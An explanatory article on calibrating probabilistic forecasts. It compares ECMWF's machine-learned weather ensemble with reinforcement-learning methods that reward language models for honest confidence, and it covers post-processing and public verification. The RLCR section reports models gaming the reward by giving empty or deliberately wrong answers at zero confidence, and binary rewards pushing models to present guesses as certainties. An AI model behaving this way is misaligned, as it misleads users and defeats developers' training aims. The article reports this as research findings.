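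Extremes are a clearer weakness. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event, but both underestimated the heaviest rain, AIFS ENS by more. Lang and Magnusson think one likely reason is its coarser grid, about 30 km compared with 9 km. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based system but makes them too weak. It doesn't underestimate every extreme, though. In a French heatwave two weeks after Storm Hans, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed temperatures than the physics-based ensemble.

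Surprisingly, AIFS ENS has too much spread for many variables above the surface, even though its training score penalises this. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows the excess between days 2 and 8 for the temperature roughly 1.5 km up.

The likely cause is a difference between training and use. In daily use, the members start from the perturbed states prepared for the physics-based ensemble. These include singular vectors, which ECMWF scaled to give that ensemble enough spread. AIFS ENS makes smaller errors, so it probably needs smaller perturbations.

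The training may add to the problem because both practice members start from the same unperturbed state, which contains errors of its own. The network may therefore learn to represent those errors through its random numbers, and the perturbed starting states then add them a second time. Lang and colleagues suggest that including perturbed states in training should help separate the two sources. In their first tests, changing the size of the perturbations improved reliability.

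### What version 2 changed

The second version of AIFS ENS, which entered service on 12 May 2026, uses a different training score. The first version's score judged each grid point separately, which left the pattern across the map partly unconstrained. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) uses simple waves to demonstrate the problem. Forecast waves of the wrong length scored as well as those of the right length, because both take the same range of values at any single point. In real forecasts, judging each point separately led to too much small-scale variation, visible as wobbly contour lines.

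Their solution was to split each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and calculate the CRPS for both. In their tests, this made the maps more realistic without changing forecast accuracy. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) then trained low-resolution models on scores calculated over many grid points together. Overall accuracy was again broadly similar, so this kind of training seems to work with scores other than the CRPS.

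ECMWF also had a more urgent reason to upgrade AIFS ENS. It was about to change the physics-based system that supplies the model's starting states, and the first version performed worse when it started from the new system's states. ECMWF therefore gave the second version some extra training on data from the new system and launched it on the same day as that system. In describing the upgrade, ECMWF didn't present any of the changes as a remedy for overdispersion.

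### How a simple reward encourages guessing

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many language models to work through hard questions. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. For questions with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

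If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training therefore favours guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds, so training doesn't discourage the model from presenting a guess as a certainty.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in this way. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. After training, the model's stated confidence was nearly always 90 to 100%, but only 63% of its answers were right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as if its stated confidence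 had always been 100%. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then tried a different reward, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. The table shows the reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

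| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the formula for the expected Brier score from earlier, the average reward for an answer that has a probability p of being right is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated probability q equals p, the model's true chance of being right, so the model does best by reporting p. An honest model's average reward is p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

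Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula differently in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine users who each accept an answer only above some level of confidence, and average the reward over every possible level. They also tried putting the user's level in the question and letting the model decide whether to answer, but the model refused about equally often whatever level they gave it.

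### Why an unbounded penalty can fail

A language model chooses the answer that the program will mark, whereas a weather model can't choose which weather to forecast. If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, the language model could therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

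RLCR closes the loophole by rewarding correct answers as well, but this doesn't work with every proper score. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest model's average reward is

p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, which is higher than the expected reward for the model's best answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correct answers would lower this threshold but could not remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer is enough to remove the threshold.

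The researchers tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The one trained with the Brier score was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But the logarithmic version didn't collapse on HotpotQA. It was right 59.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than RLCR, so the loophole can cause a collapse on some tasks but doesn't always.

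### How well the new reward works

The table shows the main results. The other tasks are six sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense, which the model did not train on.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | Other tasks: right | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
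| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the task it was trained for, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other tasks, it left half as much calibration error as ordinary training did. The remaining ECE of 0.21 is still larger than the gap Sánchez found between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy on financial documents.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to write one, its ECE was still 0.34.

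Results with other models are less impressive. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with RLCR and found that it can also reduce accuracy more than the original results suggest. One model, based on Llama, was right 52% of the time, compared with 59% after ordinary training. Their own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the ECE modestly, from 0.22 to 0.18 on mathematics and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other subjects.

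### Why the reward may not reach low confidence

Wang and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely gave a confidence below 50%, and offer this as an explanation for the weaker results. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training had mostly moved the few confidence values the model used often closer to its average accuracy. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39% but its average confidence fell by less than 10%.

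Their remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, so the targets still average 60%. With this preparation, five reinforcement-learning methods produced better calibration and ranking at similar accuracy.

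Models can also be trained on the Brier score without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the probability that a model gives to each confidence value from 0 to 100 and trains the model to reduce the average Brier score over those values. On HotpotQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. A training method that works well on one model may therefore work much less well on another of similar size.

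*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR so that the model gives several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Like a weather ensemble, such a list shows the reader the alternatives. On a set of medical cases, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR, and used less than half as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

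### Small models and leading ones

All of these experiments used open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance's AI research group, compared their trained 4-billion-parameter model with larger models from 2025. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did (area under the ROC curve of 90% versus 71%). GPT-5 solved far more of the problems, and the two models had about the same calibration error.

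The paper concludes that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects, but its results on obscure factual questions only partly support this. The small model had trained only on mathematics and got 6% of these questions right. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, still far above GPT-5's 0.10.

It isn't clear whether any leading developer rewards calibration in this way. In the mathematics test, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with stated confidence in OpenAI's models but hardly at all in the other leading models. A difference in training could explain this, but testing the finished models can't show what that difference was.

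### Learning from outcomes

Weather ensembles had too little spread and language models were overconfident when they were trained with scores that ignored uncertainty. Training with a proper score improved both. The main difference between them is what they can learn from.

AIFS ENS was trained on almost four decades of reconstructed weather, given every six hours at 542,080 points around the globe. Neighbouring points and hours are far from independent, but the record still covers most kinds of weather the model will have to forecast. Comparing each forecast with the record also shows how far off it was, so the network can learn from the size of its errors. The RLCR model was trained on 20,000 questions of one type, and a program marked each answer only as right or wrong by comparing it with the expected text. People ask chatbots about many other things, often with no agreed answer to mark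 against.

Even the weather model became less reliable when its starting states differed from those it was trained on. ECMWF could measure the problem within days by comparing forecasts with observations, and could retrain the model on data from the new system. A language-model developer can do the same only for tasks where someone checks the answers.

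## Correcting probabilities after the model has run

A user who can't retrain a model can still correct its output. Weather services have done this since the late 1960s and rarely publish raw ensemble output as the forecast for a particular town. A grid-box average can differ from the temperature measured there. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) also reports that both of ECMWF's ensembles, one physics-based and one machine-learned, often have systematic errors that need statistical correction.

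Meteorologists call this correction post-processing. One of the simplest kinds is relabelling a forecaster's 90% and 10% as 70% and 30%, as in the earlier example.

### Model output statistics

In 1968 Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the US weather service proposed comparing a computer model's past forecasts with what weather stations then recorded, and using the relationship to correct new forecasts. The method became known as model output statistics, or MOS. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, gives the equation as

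Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

The Xs are predictors. NOAA's *What is MOS?* lists three kinds that the US service uses: the model's forecasts, earlier observations, and facts about the place and its climate. The a's are the numbers that give the smallest squared error on past cases. For rain, Y is 1 for past wet periods and 0 for dry ones, so the equation's result for a new case is an estimated probability of rain. The result sometimes falls below 0 or above 1 because the equation doesn't limit it.

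The regression can correct a model's regular errors without anyone knowing their cause. If the model regularly forecasts too little rain on one side of a mountain, the regression detects this in the record and adjusts for it. Automatic rain probabilities for the eastern United States began in February 1969. In January 1972 a version for the whole contiguous country replaced the probabilities that forecasters at the national centre had produced by judgement. According to Antolik's *Model Output Statistics (MOS)* (2012), the system had 9 million equations and produced 75 million forecasts a day, and about a dozen meteorologists maintained it. The National Weather Service says that almost every major national weather service uses the technique.

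Glahn and Lowry said from the start that the model should change little while the past forecasts accumulate and stay essentially the same while the equations are in use. Their own early forecasts of maximum temperature and frozen precipitation had leftover biases, which they suspected were partly due to changes in the model.

### Correcting the spread as well

An ordinary regression gives the same margin of error every day and so throws away what an ensemble's spread reveals. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, kept that information. Their method turns the ensemble into a normal distribution with

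mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

They gave each member its own b because their five members took their starting states from different sources. One b is enough when the members are interchangeable. Together, a and b remove systematic errors in the mean, c adds the uncertainty that remains even when all the members agree, and d sets how much the spread counts. If the spread is unrelated to the error, d is close to zero and the margin is nearly the same every day.

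A computer looks for the four numbers that give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. Suppose it finds a = 2, b = 0.95, c = 2 and d = 2, and today's members average 20°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The corrected mean is 2 + 0.95 × 20 = 21°C. The corrected variance is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2°C. The table also treats the raw ensemble as a normal distribution.

| | Raw | Corrected |
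|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 18.4 to 21.6°C | 17.7 to 24.3°C |
| Chance of more than 23°C | 0.1% | 16% |
| CRPS if the day reaches 22°C | 1.45 | 0.66 |
| CRPS if the day reaches 20°C | 0.23 | 0.66 |

On a day that reaches exactly 20°C, the correction makes the forecast worse. It improves forecasts only on average, and only if future errors resemble past ones.

Gneiting and colleagues tried the method on two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. The range of the five members should have contained the observation two-thirds of the time, but did so only 28.7% of the time. Removing each member's systematic error raised the figure to only 31.1%. The full correction raised it to 68.6%, with ranges about twice as wide. The correction can also narrow the range, as it did in 28% of their air-pressure forecasts.

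They fitted the numbers to the 40 most recent days of forecasts. With fewer than 30 days the estimates were too noisy, and beyond 45 the forecasts slowly got worse again, presumably because the model's errors change with the seasons.

### Rerunning the past

An archive of several years of forecasts would cover every season, but most of it would come from older versions of the model. The centre can avoid this by running a reforecast, in which it starts today's model from the state of the atmosphere on a past date and compares the result with what happened.

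*Using the ECMWF reforecast dataset to calibrate EPS forecasts* (Hagedorn, 2008) describes how this works for a forecast issued in mid-May 2008. ECMWF had rerun its current model from five dates in May in each of the previous 18 years, which gave 90 past cases from the same season, all with that model's errors.

Hagedorn tested the four-number correction on autumn temperatures at 250 European stations. Corrected forecasts for four to five days ahead were as good as raw forecasts for one day ahead. A correction learned from the last 30 days of ordinary forecasts did almost as well at short range, but at long range it hardly improved on the raw output. Most of the error in a ten-day forecast is random, so finding the systematic part takes a much larger sample.

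Richardson et al., in *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, later tested corrections at up to about 4,000 stations worldwide. Correction typically improved forecasts for particular places as much as 10 to 20 years of model development would. The percentage gain was as large in 2014 as in 2004, so improvements to the model hadn't made correction any less useful.

Richardson et al. had weaker evidence for reforecasts than Hagedorn did. For temperature in the winter of 2013–14, corrections from reforecasts and from recent forecasts performed equally well at every forecast range. The reforecasts had only five members, too few to estimate spread properly. Still, in some periods, corrections learned from older versions of the model made a growing number of rain and cloud forecasts worse. Richardson et al. suspected that model upgrades were the cause but had not confirmed it.

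ECMWF now reruns its model for the same dates in each of the past 20 years. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, it produces these reforecasts every four days. After the upgrade of 12 May 2026, reforecasts for the longer-range system began with the new version the next day, according to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*. Users who make their own corrections also had to prepare. ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) warned that the upgrade could "critically impact your processing chains", and the centre had supplied test data for several months.

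### Correcting ECMWF's two ensembles

In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) applied the same corrections to the physics-based ensemble and to AIFS ENS, the machine-learned one. They used both systems' forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground at 9,246 weather stations, issued between July and November 2025. For each of the 79 days from 13 September, they fitted the corrections to the previous 60 days and scored the corrected forecasts. Wind speed can't be negative, so they cut the normal distribution off at zero.

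Both raw ensembles were strongly underdispersed, and their CRPS was worse than that of a forecast made up of the station's last 50 wind measurements. AIFS ENS has too much spread for many variables higher in the atmosphere, so its lack of spread here probably comes from local variations in wind that a grid-box average can't show.

After correction, both ensembles beat the station's recent record up to day 11, and the difference between them shrank. The raw machine-learned forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics-based ones at every range. With the four-number correction, the physics-based system was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. Much of its advantage had therefore come from systematic error in the machine-learned forecasts that a simple formula could remove. Anyone choosing between two models whose forecasts will be corrected before use should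 compare them after correction.

Kocsis and Baran also tried quantile regression, which fits 50 points of the distribution separately and so doesn't assume a particular shape. It gave flatter rank histograms, but the four-number method had a better CRPS during the first week. One likely reason is that the four-number method needs less data. Sixty days were enough to fit it for every station separately, whereas quantile regression required pooling the stations into 100 groups. The study covers one variable in one season, and ECMWF has since replaced both versions, so the fitted numbers are out of date.

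### Softening an AI model's probabilities

The nearest equivalent for a language model is temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number, T. It raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives four options 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, then T = 2 changes them to 47%, 22%, 18% and 13%. A T below 1 makes the model more confident. The options stay in the same order, so the model's answer doesn't change.

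A developer chooses the temperature, T, that gives the best score on questions with known answers. Fitting this single number takes only a modest set of questions, but it can't correct every kind of error in a model's confidence. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A T above 1 would lower confidence on both, making the underconfidence on easy questions worse.

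Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling because it assumes only that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises. Suppose a model gave equal numbers of answers at four confidence levels, and was right on 50% of those given at 60% confidence, 65% at 70%, 55% at 80%, and 80% at 90%. Accuracy falls between the 70% and 80% groups, so the method merges them and gives both their average accuracy of 60%. After that, a stated 60% becomes 50%, 70% and 80% both become 60%, and 90% becomes 80%. Isotonic regression needs more marked answers than temperature scaling, and in this example it removes the model's distinction between 70% and 80% confidence.

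Weather models work with numerical records and have still needed outside correction for more than fifty years. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) consider a language model's need for outside calibration a structural flaw, and they propose a different class of model trained on numerical records. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio.

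### A range with a guarantee

Conformal prediction corrects a range instead of a probability. Suppose a program estimates delivery times, and for each of 99 past deliveries someone has recorded how many minutes off its estimate was, early or late. The 90th smallest of these errors is 12 minutes. If the program estimates 45 minutes for the next delivery, the range is 33 to 57 minutes.

This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true time if the new delivery and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred was equally likely, as with a shuffled pack of cards. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. No other condition is needed, so the program can be a bad one and its errors can have any distribution.

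For a question with several options, the error can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the 90th smallest of 99 such errors is 0.88, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 12%. In the example with 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, it would keep the first two options.

The guarantee holds only on average across all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. If 90% of a hospital's patients are adults, whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time, and 10% are children, whose ranges contain it 45% of the time, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of 99 past cases. True coverage varies from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%.

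A valid range may also be useless. In the delivery example, the margin is 12 minutes for every trip, whether across the street or across the city. Dividing each past error by an estimate of that case's uncertainty, such as an ensemble's spread, lets the margin vary from case to case.

### When the settings change

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models under 12 combinations of settings that companies often change to save money or adjust behaviour. Each combination paired one of three ways of storing the model's internal numbers, two of which use less precision to save memory, with one of four values of T. Operators can set T when they run a model, as well as fit it afterwards.

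The table shows how often the sets contained the right answer when the target was 90%. The models always ran with the lowest T and the most compressed storage, and only the settings used to calculate the threshold varied.

| Task | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
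| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

In the four-option example, setting T = 0.5 changes the probabilities to 93%, 4%, 2% and 0.5%. A 12% threshold from the old setting now keeps only the first option, so the set leaves out the second option even when it is right.

Doula and Mühlhäuser could not predict which changes would do harm. The same kind of change caused severe failures for one model and hardly any for another. On a fourth task, commands for a phone, average coverage changed by only a few points. Calculating a threshold for every combination and using the most cautious one restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but made the lists of options longer.

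A change in the world can be just as damaging. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the case of COVID-19. On the tasks where coverage collapsed, the largest gap between the old and new distributions of scores was 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. No threshold learned from the old scores could have maintained coverage after a shift that large.

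### Reforecasts for a language model

When a company replaces its language model, corrections fitted to the old version may not suit the new one, just as when a weather centre upgrades its forecasting model. The equivalent of a reforecast would be to run every new version, with the settings it will have after release, on a fixed set of questions with known answers, and refit the corrections before release. This is fairly simple for tasks such as reading invoices. A firm can keep a few hundred marked examples private and run each new version on them, which is far less work than reforecasting 20 years of weather.

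For forecasts of world events, the model may already know the outcomes. A physics-based weather model run from a date in 2010 has no memory of what happened the next day. A language model trained on text up to December 2025 may have read who won an election in 2024. (A machine-learned weather model could have a similar problem, because its training data include many of the past dates. Kocsis and Baran avoided it by using only forecasts issued in real time.)

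Contaminated questions would distort the correction as well as the score. If a model's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time because it partly memorized the outcomes in training, the fitted correction will leave those forecasts unchanged, even if only 70% of its 90% forecasts about future events come true.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the Brier score to show that even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. If the forecast without leaked information would have been 40% for an event that happened, the penalty would have been 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.09. A forecast of 100% would have reduced it to zero, so the leak provides three-quarters of the possible improvement.

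They also planted leaks. They gave two copies of an open model the same extra training, except that only one copy's documents revealed the outcomes of forecasting questions. One revealing document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The leaks exaggerated the model's skill most on the hardest fifth of questions, where the gain was 13 times larger than on the easiest fifth.

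Researchers usually check for contamination by testing whether a model does better on questions settled before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie found that this doesn't work. They gave five leading models only questions settled at least 30 days after that cutoff, whose answers the models can't have memorised, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern as leakage.

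A better test is whether the model's advantage over a second model, one that can't have seen the answers, drops suddenly at the cutoff. GPT-5.5's advantage in Brier score over archived real-time forecasts from two related models was 0.078 larger just before its cutoff than just after. Against other companies' models, the drop was smaller and could have been chance. Tests of several other models found no significant leakage, but they could have missed effects below roughly 0.05 to 0.1, which is large for a Brier score.

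Choosing only questions settled after the cutoff removes most of this danger. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff doesn't prove that later training included nothing newer. Its audit also found possible leaks in the search results for 14 of 76 questions on which the model could search the web.

Choosing test questions by when they were settled can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test set restricted to questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have been settled by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another set.

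A fixed set of forecasting questions also becomes less usable as models are updated. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for any model whose cutoff falls after the question opened, so each version with a later cutoff loses some questions that its predecessor could use. If a company releases a model four months after its cutoff, only four months of outcomes on release day are more recent than its training data, compared with ECMWF's 20 years. And because a model's knowledge becomes outdated, a correction fitted to those four months may not suit the model a year later. For forecasts of world events, it is therefore more realistic to follow the pattern of Gneiting and colleagues' 40-day window, recording forecasts as the model makes them, waiting for the outcomes, and refitting the correction continually.

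## Public records, outside checks and the incentives of forecasters

A forecaster who records every forecast before the outcome is known can use the record to correct later forecasts. If the record is public, others can use it to check the forecaster. Weather services do this routinely, and they have the advantage that anyone can score their forecasts against the same thermometers and rain gauges.

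### What weather centres publish

National services score their own forecasts against station observations, as the American service has done with its rain probabilities since the 1960s. When ECMWF introduces a new version of a model, it publishes a scorecard, a grid of symbols showing whether the new version did better or worse than the old one for each variable, region and forecast range. Readers can therefore see which variables got worse even if the average improved.

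ECMWF also keeps a public list of known faults in AIFS ENS, its machine-learned ensemble. The list includes the excess spread described earlier and traces of rain in deserts. Each entry describes a fault and the status of work on it. ECMWF greys out entries that no longer apply but leaves them on the page, because they still matter to anyone studying old forecasts.

TIGGE, a shared archive of ensemble forecasts, turned 20 in October 2026. It grew out of a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) research programme, and 13 forecasting centres now contribute to it. According to *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), the founders wanted researchers to compare ensembles from different centres, combine them and correct their systematic errors. The archive's staff keep the data in a consistent form as every centre continues to change its model. Researchers can therefore look up what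 each centre forecast before a particular storm, without relying on the centres to choose which forecasts to release.

### The AI Weather Quest

Since August 2025, ECMWF has also run the AI Weather Quest, a live competition for machine-learning forecasts endorsed by the WMO. Every week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world for two periods, 19 to 25 days ahead and 26 to 32 days ahead. For each place, they give the probability that the week will fall in each fifth of the local climate, which for temperature runs from the coldest fifth to the warmest. The base-rate forecast is 20% for every fifth.

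The score works like the CRPS, but with five categories instead of every possible temperature. It adds up the probabilities from the coldest fifth upwards, compares each running total with the total a perfect forecast would have given, and sums the squared differences. The table shows the calculation for a week that fell in the second-warmest fifth.

| | Coldest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Warmest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
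| Forecast | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Running total, forecast | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Running total, base rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The squared errors add up to 0.30 for the forecast and 0.60 for the base rate, so the skill is 1 − 0.30/0.60, or 50%. If the week had been in the coldest fifth, the skill would have been −58%.

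ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out rules that prevent several ways of exaggerating a model's skill. To enter the ranking for a 13-week season, a team has to submit forecasts every week with the same model, so it can't skip weeks that look difficult. Of the 60 models in the first season, only 13 qualified. Withdrawn models stay on the website, as do earlier versions of teams' method descriptions. One weakness is that the leaderboard ranks each team by its best model, which gives a team with several models more chances of a lucky score.

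ECMWF scores the forecasts and also enters its own model, so it matters that others can repeat the calculation. It publishes the scoring code and, after each season, the forecasts. From the second year, it plans to release the forecasts as soon as each week's submissions close.

Beating the base rate three or four weeks ahead has proved difficult. In the season from December 2025 to February 2026, only 7 of the 18 eligible teams did so, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026). The winner was MicroEnsemble, a team from Microsoft, Rhiza Research and several universities. It had also come first for every variable and both forecast ranges in the previous season. MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* describes a post-processing method that uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that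 only post-processing improved on physics-based forecasts of temperature and pressure. Machine learning brought clearer gains for rainfall.

Over the first year, a growing number of models beat the base rate. When a member of the competition's advisory board asked whether existing teams were improving or new ones were joining, ECMWF separately counted the models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that the number of these models that beat the base rate stayed fairly stable, so most of the increase came from new entrants. Some periods, including recent heatwaves, also seem to have been easier to forecast. A leaderboard can therefore show rapid progress even if few of the models have improved.

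### The Weather Channel's rain probabilities

Commercial forecasts haven't always had a public record. The Weather Channel, an American television network, did not archive its rain probabilities, so Bickel and Kim copied them from its website every day for 14 months, starting in November 2004, for *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). They compared 169,163 forecasts, covering 42 places, with hourly rain records from nearby weather stations.

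Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. When the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The company issued this forecast 4,930 times, more than any other same-day forecast.

The long-range forecasts had a different problem. The table shows how often the company gave each probability eight days ahead.

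| Chance of rain | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 3,395 | 3,271 | 2,907 | 1,810 | 1,255 | 95 | 4,082 | 0 |

Almost a quarter of these forecasts were for 60%, and hardly any were for 50%. Nobody can justify so many forecasts of 0% and 60% eight days ahead. The skill at that range was −12%, which means the forecasts did worse than forecasting the base rate every time.

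Bickel and Kim, who worked with Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the company, attributed the excess of rain to how the forecasts were made, rather than to the fear of complaints that Lichtenstein and colleagues blamed in Salt Lake City. The forecasters didn't set the probability directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest changes to the numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same.

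Beyond six days, the forecasters rarely adjusted the computer guidance, so the lack of 50% forecasts came from the guidance itself. Bickel and Kim could not explain it.

These reasons show that a company can publish misleading probabilities without anyone intending to, though they don't rule out commercial motives. The forecasters' tools kept the words and numbers consistent, but nothing in the procedure Bickel and Kim describe compared the numbers with how often it rained. A public score would have given the company a reason to make that comparison.

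### An audit of three providers

Bickel and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale from November 2008 to October 2010. They collected 12.8 million rain forecasts for 734 weather stations from the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and another company, CustomWeather. The table gives each provider's skill over the base rate.

| Season and range | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
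|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day | 46.9% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| October–March, 3 days | 32.9% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| October–March, 8 days | – | −4.1% | −12.4% |
| April–September, 1 day | 35.8% | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| April–September, 3 days | 22.3% | 19.9% | 25.5% |
| April–September, 8 days | – | −9.3% | −10.2% |

In most cases, The Weather Channel added no skill to the free government forecasts. In the western states its forecasts extended up to three hours further ahead, which put it at a slight disadvantage. But in the Northeast, where the forecast periods matched exactly, its skill was 11 to 25% lower than the government's in the cool season. CustomWeather did best at three days, but it forecast rain over 24 hours instead of 12, so the comparison isn't quite fair. CustomWeather also sold probabilities for up to 14 days ahead, and from the seventh day on these were worse than forecasting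 the base rate.

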